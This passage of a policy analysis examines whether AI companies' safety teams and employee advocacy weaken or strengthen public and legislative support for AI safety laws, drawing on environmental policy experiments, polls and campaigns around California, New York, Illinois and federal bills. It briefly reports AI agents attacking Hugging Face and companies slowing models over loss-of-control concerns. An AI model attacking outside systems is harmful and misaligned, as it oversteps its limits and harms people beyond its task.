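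The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so a single company's safety team should weaken support for a law less than a joint promise would. The White House accord of September 2026 and the earlier commitments that Wang and colleagues scored both resemble an industry-wide program more than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does.

Malhotra and colleagues compared modest voluntary programs with much stricter regulation. If the result applies to AI, voluntary safety work might shift people's support from a demanding bill like SB 1047 to a mild one like SB 53, without making them oppose regulation altogether.

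### A mild measure and a carbon tax

A government's own mild policy can have a similar effect. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers asked people about a carbon tax and a "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without forcing them. The nudge would enroll households in a renewable energy plan by default. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers instead varied which policy they asked about first.

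| Comparison | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about first | Support for the tax when the nudge was also available, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with about 400 people | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax described as more costly | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax and the energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax and an unrelated retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
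| General public, order of questions changed | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, order changed | 76% | 59% |

The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent. The retirement nudge left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people did not simply dislike having two policies. A company's safety team might therefore weaken support for an AI safety law, though its donations to schools probably would not.

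The policy school graduates are the most relevant participants, because 54 percent of them had held a job influencing public policy. They showed the effect despite their expertise. They also rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, although a tax would cut emissions far more.

The last experiment tested two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax fell from 70 to 60 percent when the nudge came first, though this drop was again not statistically significant by the usual standard. When the researchers explained that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, support for the tax was 72 percent. When they instead explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, it was 73 percent. Neither explanation made the nudge less popular.

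This suggests that people reject the stronger policy partly because they overestimate the weaker one. If so, legislators who learn that executives can overrule a safety team might support a law without thinking less of the team. But the nudge was a policy participants could choose, whereas a safety team exists whether or not legislators approve of it.

### Experiments that found no such effect

Other researchers have looked for this loss of support, often called crowding out, and not found it. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, ran an experiment with 2,051 people in Switzerland shortly before a national vote on a climate law. Each participant divided 1,000 Swiss francs between two real investment funds. Only the treatment group learned that one was a climate fund, and 76 percent of that group chose it, compared with 30 percent of the control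 group.

Participants could then donate part of their payout to the campaign for or against the law. Donations to the supporting campaign, minus donations to its opponents, averaged 35.1 francs among people who had been offered a climate fund and 31.2 francs in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from crowding out.

The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues, 2026), adds a British experiment with similar results. The University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026) reports a small increase in support for climate policy across both countries. The design is strong because participants gave up real money during a real campaign.

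*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) also found no crowding out in Iran or Australia. Participants rated lifestyle changes, government policies or a mixture of the two. In the second experiment, with about 600 Australians, one group saw only individual solutions and another saw only government policies, which should have made any effect easier to detect. All groups still supported government action.

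The same article describes an earlier experiment in which people became less supportive of a carbon tax after recalling their past environmental actions. The effect disappeared and even reversed when they thought about how those actions fitted their values. Small changes in wording may therefore determine whether people see their own efforts as a reason to stop or do more.

But people invest in a fund or eat less meat themselves, whereas a company runs a safety team, so survey respondents get no moral satisfaction from it. Experiments on corporate action are a closer comparison, and *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes their results as contradictory. ("ESG" refers to companies' environmental, social and governance efforts.) In one study, voluntary action by an entire industry reduced support for strict rules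 such as a ban on certain insecticides. In another, commitments by individual companies moderately increased support for regulation.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, set out to test whether voluntary practices such as selling cage-free eggs lead people to conclude that the private sector has solved the problem, or make them more willing to require the practice by law. Support for a law could grow because, if one egg producer manages without cages, for example, its competitors will struggle to argue that this is impossible.

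The number of companies that act might explain some of the disagreement. A law seems unnecessary when every company acts, but action by only one shows that the practice is feasible and draws attention to the companies that have not adopted it. This explanation would fit Malhotra and colleagues' result, although the experiments also differ in their subjects and wording. If it is right, Anthropic's safety team could increase support for a law while the White House accord reduced it.

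Even an industry-wide effort may not have to replace a law. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between pairs of policies that combined voluntary company action with government oversight and whose features were randomly varied. People preferred policies with transparency, monitoring and a trigger for new legislation if the voluntary action failed. The White House accord mentions possibly turning its steps into law but has no such trigger.

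### Current opinion about AI companies

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed.

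Other polls from the same weeks found similar concern. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

These polls give only indirect evidence of whether people think companies should regulate themselves, and people who distrust a chief executive may still trust the company's safety researchers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more direct evidence from a seven-country experiment in which people judged different ways of regulating AI, including self-regulation. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, while those in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

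The same survey found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, were more supportive. Distrust of AI companies may therefore explain less of the demand for regulation than the American polls suggest, though the survey shows only correlations.

Support for regulation can be high even if internal safety teams crowd some of it out. Without safety teams, support for independent standards might have been 92 percent, or it might have been 80 percent because fewer people would have heard insiders' warnings. A poll taken at one time cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

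### A test for AI safety teams

A limited search found no experiment in which people learned about AI companies' safety work, commitments or warnings before giving their views on a law. The closest was a brief experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). AI researchers and members of the public imagined that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe its largest model had subjective experience. The experiment varied whether the scenario included safeguards, but measured support for the company's project rather than for regulation.

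A better test would give four randomly chosen groups the same bill. One group would read only the bill. Another would also read that the company has an internal safety team, a third that some of the company's employees want the bill to pass, and a fourth both facts. The results might look like these invented figures for support:

| | No mention of employees' views | Employees ask for the law |
|---|---|---|
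| No mention of a safety team | 70% | 76% |
| Safety team mentioned | 62% | 74% |

In this example, a silent safety team reduces support by 8 points. The employees' request adds 6 points when participants have not heard of a safety team and 12 when they have, perhaps because the team makes the request more credible. Support is therefore 4 points higher when participants read about both the team and the request than when they read only the bill. Researchers who told participants only about the team would miss this and conclude that safety teams are bad for regulation.

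Researchers would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 8-point drop. To detect the 6-point difference between the two effects of the employees' request, they would need about 1,800 in each group, or roughly 7,200 in total. With a small experiment, researchers could therefore find that safety teams reassure people but miss how employees' advocacy changes that effect.

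If 86 percent of people already support a general safety standard, the employees' request can add little support. A bill that required costly audits or let regulators stop a release would leave more room for opinions to move in either direction. The researchers could also tell some participants that executives may overrule the team, to see whether this removes any crowding out, as information about the nudge's weakness did in the carbon tax experiments. Legislative staff would be more informative participants than the general public, but recruiting 7,200 of them would be impossible.

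### Applying environmental results to AI

The environmental experiments suggest that people sometimes treat a partial solution as enough. The same could easily happen with AI, because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions but see little of a safety team's work.

Distrust could make the effect smaller. If most people doubt AI executives' motives, they may dismiss a new safety team as public relations. But industry-wide promises backed by respected outside evaluators might be more convincing.

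Another difference is that households would pay a carbon tax directly, whereas an AI safety law would mainly burden a few large companies, so people may have less reason to look for an easier alternative to the law. The evidence on whether cost matters in this way is mixed. Telling people that the carbon tax would reduce other taxes removed the crowding out, but describing it as more costly did not make the crowding out noticeably worse.

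The largest difference between AI and the environmental experiments is that AI companies' own employees have publicly called for stronger safety measures. Most of the experiments described what companies or individuals did but included no similar calls from employees. They are therefore better evidence about whether a safety team's presence reassures people than about the team's overall political effect.

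### From survey answers to votes

A change in survey answers may not last until a vote. Participants usually read a short description and answer at once, while real voters hear from both sides for weeks. Heeb and colleagues report that support for the Swiss climate law fell from 72 percent in mid-May 2023 to 63 percent in early June, and that 59.1 percent of voters approved it later that month. The 13-point difference between the first poll and the result is about as large as many effects in the carbon tax experiments. Two years earlier, Swiss voters had narrowly rejected another climate law that polls had indicated would pass.

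Political institutions can also block a law that most people support. Kolcava and colleagues mention a Swiss proposal on companies' supply chains that won a majority of the national vote but failed because it did not win in enough of the country's states. In the United States, a committee can refuse to advance a popular bill, or a governor can veto it.

A fall in public support also does not necessarily change a legislator's position. If support for an AI law drops from 80 to 72 percent, a legislator who follows public opinion still has good reason to vote for it. The drop matters more if the people who lose interest would otherwise have called the legislator's office or donated to a campaign.

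Even a small effect on legislators could decide a close vote. A bill needs 21 votes to pass California's 40-member Senate. If 22 senators support it and two of them decide that companies' safety teams have made it unnecessary, the bill fails. If 35 support it, it still passes after losing two votes.

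## How insiders have affected campaigns for AI laws

Since 2024, current employees, former employees and executives of AI companies have all tried to influence AI laws, sometimes on opposite sides. If two or three votes can decide a bill, the people best placed to change them may be those who have worked on the models. But employees who contradict their company may lose their jobs, and former employees may still be under confidentiality agreements. Executives speak for their companies, which have a commercial interest in what the law requires.

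### Staff and companies on SB 1047

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill reported that they wrote that without effective government oversight they were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking publicly. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*, they thought ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much because those laws focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered the risks that worried them.

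OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's call for government regulation and had been the first AI company to make one. That summer it opposed SB 1047. It argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, while Google and Meta sent their own concerns to Scott Wiener, the bill's author (ThePrint). OpenAI may have sincerely preferred a federal law, but Congress was not close to passing one, so blocking the state bill meant there would be no law for the time being.

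Anthropic was more favorable, but it also wanted a weaker bill. In its first letter on SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and had found the policy effective and a reasonable burden for any company able to spend the more than $100 million it would take to train a model covered by the bill. But it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to penalize companies only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

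Legislators adopted many of these changes. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's suggested version. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

Two days later, two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), accused the company of fearmongering and making excuses in opposing the bill. They disagreed with some of Anthropic's amendments, but quoted its view that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden" as evidence that OpenAI's objections were weak. A company's claim that a rule is unworkable is less convincing when a direct competitor says it could comply.

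In September, after the bill had passed both houses, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they expected the most powerful models to pose severe risks soon. Signatories still working at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly disagreeing with their employers, while those at Anthropic took less risk.

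Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to follow the law, also supported the bill, although he said it was a "tough call" (Fortune, 2024). A business coalition asked Newsom to veto it. In its letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that AI safety rules were "critical" but objected to the bill's liability rules and its requirement that developers be able to shut models down.

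Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings. He did not argue that companies' safety teams had made the law unnecessary, so his stated reasons, which may not have been his only ones, do not support the theory that insiders reassured him. He vetoed the bill despite staff warnings and a poll, cited by its supporters, in which 82 percent of California voters backed its core provisions.

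### The three state laws that passed

Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. The bill left out the yearly audits and shutdown requirement of SB 1047. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, why the company had favored a law mainly about disclosure. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules could have imposed costs while missing the main risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that later laws could use.

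That is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, and it resembles the argument in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. It was also convenient for Anthropic, which already published much of what SB 53 would require and could therefore support the law with few changes to its own practices.

Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. An early version of the RAISE Act required yearly independent audits, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before the bill became law. Illinois later required such audits. Anthropic supported both laws, so its support alone cannot explain why only the Illinois law requires audits.

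Executives' political activity can also differ from their company's official position. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a political action committee. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. A legislator considering a similar bill might worry about attracting the same opposition, whatever OpenAI said about it.

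None of these three bills seems to have prompted a staff letter as prominent as the one on SB 1047. Employees may have seen less need to campaign for milder bills, or thought that the 2024 letter had achieved little. Some may have advised legislators privately.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a much larger group of employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, which might make models improve faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

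The AI employees were asking for the ability to slow AI later, not for a slowdown now. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) made this distinction, but ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. A legislator who saw only ABC7's headline might think the employees wanted something much more drastic.

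The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, and akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, copied the list that day.

| Employer | Signatories at launch | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The signatories included OpenAI's head of safety and Google's vice president for AI safety, but also software engineers, sales staff and a recruiter. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. The total had grown to 1,224 by the time thezvi endorsed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

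OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter too, so most of the signatories were agreeing with their employers, unlike the OpenAI staff who had supported SB 1047. Signing carried little risk, which makes the letter weaker evidence of independent judgment. But it showed legislators that two of the biggest companies would not openly oppose developing such tools.

Even with that endorsement, 267 people, or 24 percent, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their employers and others may have wanted to avoid publicity, so the figure does not show how many felt pressure to stay silent.

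The letter also did not commit anyone to supporting a particular bill. In 2024, the 120 employees had asked Newsom to sign a specific bill, and anyone could see whether he did. A company can endorse "tools" for pacing AI and still oppose every bill that would create them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment that companies should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. That work could help bring about a law or become a reason to postpone one.

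### Amodei's proposals and OpenAI's memo

Amodei had already proposed binding rules in his June essay. He compared advanced AI models to airplanes, which need testing and certification before they can carry passengers, and argued that disclosure was no longer enough. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test powerful models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

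Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal published alongside the essay, would regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase for repeated violations. Anthropic also opposed letting federal law displace state law (federal preemption) unless the federal law was at least as strong as its proposal.

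This last condition matters because companies often call for federal rules when a state is about to act. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a weaker national law, a company could truthfully say it had supported federal regulation. Anthropic's condition makes that harder, at least if Anthropic keeps to it during negotiations.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for going further because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that more capable agents with similar goals could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps: companies would host outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China.

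Amodei wrote that the second step would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. A law could slow down every company without an agreement between competitors that might break antitrust rules.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
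- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- A waiting period would limit how quickly companies could use a new, much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The law would moderate the rate at which AI abilities advance across the industry.

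*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic had started waiting 14 days after training each model. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore less than a quarter as long as the one he wants Congress to consider. A company has an obvious reason to wait longer if its competitors must do the same, and this difference is an estimate of what a law could add to voluntary effort.

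The same day, OpenAI published its own memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up.

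Neither of the memo's two main principles includes a number. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the first as calling for "evolving limits" and dismisses the memo as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because the second principle would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. But without an agreed threshold or someone to enforce it, a company could accept the principle and change very little.

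Other executives spoke in favor of rules that week. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Both statements were too general to show whether Google or Microsoft would back Amodei's waiting period.

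### The White House accord

Six companies signed the voluntary accord of September 29, between Amodei's two essays on pacing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised them.

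On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government would neither limit AI development nor support calls for "guardrails", so the accord probably did not prevent a law he would otherwise have accepted.

Amodei kept campaigning for a law after signing the accord. At the White House he told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". Two months later, he cited the accord as support for bringing in embedded evaluators and asked Congress to make them mandatory. A company can build on a voluntary step in a later campaign, particularly if its competitors have also signed up to it.

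Outside experts disagreed about how much the accord was worth. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on the internet and society, said only legal liability, regulation and changes to the competitive race could reduce the risks.

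### How insiders can weaken a mandate

The simplest way insiders affect these campaigns is by reassuring people. It was easier for Trump to praise the industry's self-policing with the leaders of the main AI companies around him. The day before they signed the accord, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman then said on television that the company was pacing its progress, sometimes by not training a model. Such decisions may prevent harm, but they also suggest that companies will stop when they need to, even though no law requires them to.

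This evidence fits the experiments in which industry-wide promises reduced support for strict rules, but it does not show that anyone changed a vote. A politician who opposes regulation will look for reasons to say it is unnecessary. Trump also cited competition with China that day, and he could have relied on that argument alone if the companies had not signed an accord.

Loyalty and contracts can limit what legislators hear. In the 2024 letter, 13 people said that confidentiality agreements blocked their warnings, and nobody can count the warnings that such agreements prevented. SB 53 now protects some employees, but only for certain disclosures. Loyalty is harder to regulate. A researcher who believes that their company is more careful than its rivals may decide that public criticism would help a less careful competitor.

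Companies can also use their expertise to make a bill milder. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are the clearest example, because one can compare its requests with the changes legislators made. According to Fortune, the amendments clarified that a company would face punishment only if its model harmed the public. SB 53 is stricter in this respect, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody is hurt.

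Anthropic's defenders could reply that the amendments helped the bill get through the legislature. If so, the company gave up some of the bill's strength to improve its chance of passing, but the veto left California with neither version. Nobody knows whether the original would have passed. The episode shows that a company that supports a law's general aim can still change what the law requires.

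The details that companies negotiate can determine how much a law binds them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which a federal center would have to test every frontier model before its release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the testing missed a deadline. An understaffed center would do little more than delay releases. A company could sincerely say that it supported "mandatory evaluation" while keeping the final decision about whether to release a model.

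### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks the rules that insiders want are too heavy and help the biggest companies. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He thinks large companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

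Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. Suppose complying with a law costs any developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. The smaller company might abandon its plans to train a frontier model, leaving the larger one with less competition.

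Anthropic's June proposal addresses much of this by exempting companies below its revenue and spending thresholds, so most startups and businesses customizing a small model would have no new duties. If Congress used the same thresholds for the November plan, Sacks's objection would apply mainly to companies just above them. But VandeHei and Allen point out that AI safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and such an exemption could leave these uncovered.

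OpenAI, Google and Meta all raised objections to SB 1047, which applied to very expensive models. Their objections count against a simple version of the charge that strict rules mainly protect big developers from small ones. The companies may have expected the burden on themselves to outweigh any advantage over competitors, or hoped for a federal law that suited them better.

Amodei's proposals could still benefit Anthropic. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If a law slows every company equally, the leading one may stay ahead for longer. That gives Anthropic a motive to support pacing, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad, just as seat belt laws save lives even though seat belt makers profit from them. Legislators should focus more on a proposal's thresholds and exemptions than on whether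 the person making it would benefit.

Companies could capture AI regulation by making the rules too weak or by making them too expensive for rivals. To weaken the rules, they would ask for vague duties that their safety teams already perform. To burden rivals, they would ask for expensive duties with no exemption for smaller companies. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 look a little like the first kind of capture. Its 2026 proposal looks less like either, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own models and would exempt most small companies.

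### How insiders can strengthen a mandate

Safety staff can explain dangers that legislators would otherwise have to take on trust from companies or campaigners. When employees of several competing companies warned of biological weapons in 2024, it became harder to dismiss the risk as something invented by outsiders. Former employees can say more because they no longer need their manager's approval. Saunders and Kokotajlo knew OpenAI well enough to challenge its account of its own position with more authority than a campaign group could have.

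A statement is more convincing if it goes against the speaker's interests, so the support for SB 1047 from OpenAI, Google and Meta employees is the most convincing, because they contradicted their employers. The 2026 letter is less convincing because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei asked for a power to block Anthropic's models, which could greatly harm his company, but he would also gain if the law restrained his competitors.

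Employees have continued to influence the debate without open letters. VandeHei and Allen describe Axios reporting from late November that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, disclosing that Anthropic had delayed its release schedule and postponed training its next model by six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

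Companies with safety teams can also show that a requirement is feasible. Anthropic had followed its safety policy through two product launches before it told California that similar duties would be a reasonable burden. A legislator could cite this if another company said that nobody could comply. Anthropic gave Congress similar evidence about its newer proposals when it hosted evaluators and observed a two-week waiting period in 2026, although this doesn't show that a three-month wait would be practical.

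Amodei describes one way that good practices spread without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of something responsible it does, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He says once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in adopting the practice. This "race to the top" could make a later mandate easier to pass, because more companies would already comply and fewer would have a reason to fight it. It could also make a mandate seem less necessary. Amodei thinks voluntary action is not enough, since a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

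Insiders' warnings can support lawsuits as well as legislation. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

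The leaders who gave those warnings were mostly arguing for safety measures, but the plaintiffs are now using them as evidence that the companies should not be building the technology. The judge may decide that a general warning does not prove an unfair practice. If the plaintiffs' argument succeeds, though, company lawyers will have a good reason to tell executives and safety staff to say less in public. The lawsuit could therefore increase pressure on these companies while discouraging the kind of public warnings it relies on.

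### Comparing the two cases with the outcomes

| Proposed law | Main positions of insiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | About 120 current and former employees in favor, OpenAI, Google and Meta critical, Anthropic cautiously favorable | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Anthropic in favor, OpenAI opposed | Enacted in September 2025 without audits |
| RAISE Act, New York | Anthropic in favor | Enacted in December 2025 after losing its audit clause |
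| SB 315, Illinois | Anthropic in favor | Enacted in July 2026 with audits from 2028 |
| Federal safety law | More than 1,100 employees asked for tools to pace AI, Amodei for binding rules | None by early December 2026 |

Three states passed AI safety laws while the companies had safety teams, so the teams did not make such laws impossible. But the teams may still have had an effect, because if legislators had felt less reassured by them, those states might have passed stronger laws or other states might have passed laws too.

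The bill with the most visible support from employees failed, while the three that passed had Anthropic's support. The bills that passed were also milder, which made them easier for both a company and a governor to accept, so this pattern is weak evidence that companies' opinions matter more than those of their staff. In 2026, Anthropic also supported a federal law, but Congress did not pass one.

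The evidence that companies changed the text of a bill is stronger than the evidence that employees changed a vote. Legislators amended SB 1047 after Anthropic asked them to, and the changes match many of its requests. The employees' statement supporting SB 1047 came after the legislature had passed it, and Newsom then vetoed the bill. SB 53's whistleblower protections address one of the complaints in the June 2024 letter, but SB 1047 had also included such protections, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

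### Incidents, lobbying and elections

Incidents influence both legislators and insiders. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for his September essay, and the attack also led California officials to act. If Congress passes a law in 2027, the attack may have helped cause both the essay and the law. A researcher who noticed only that the essay came before the law could easily give Amodei too much credit.

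States can evidently pass disclosure and audit rules without a dramatic failure. California and New York legislated in 2025, before the attack. Amodei's June essay already counted SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass, so the attack cannot explain the Illinois legislature's vote, although the governor signed the bill in July. Newsom proposed baseline standards and independent testing only after the attack.

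*Pacing the Frontier* appeared in the month OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it was about automated AI research and did not mention Hugging Face. Some signatories may have signed because of the attack, which probably brought them more press attention. The month before, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, so insiders' concern was not just a reaction to one incident.

Lobbying is harder to separate from insiders' influence, because the same company often argues both for and against stricter rules. In 2024, OpenAI welcomed regulation in principle and then opposed SB 1047. In 2026, it endorsed its employees' letter, asked California to strengthen SB 53 and signed an accord that relied on self-policing. Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047, then backed three state laws and proposed a much stricter federal one. A company may change its position as the technology improves, and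 people within it may disagree.

A company's general support for "regulation" is therefore a poor guide to its influence. A better record would list each bill, the clauses the company asked legislators to add or remove, whether they did so, and what the company's safety staff had recommended. Without the staff's recommendations, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who asked to drop an audit thought that audits would not work or did not want one.

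Elections could soon matter more than insiders' efforts. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown in the midterms that they were unhappy about AI. She thinks some Republicans may also be willing to work on safety legislation.

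Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so supporters would need many Republicans. Those Republicans may listen more to executives whom Trump has praised than to safety researchers they have never heard of. But the executives would have to ask for votes on a particular bill, and by early December only Amodei had come close to describing one.
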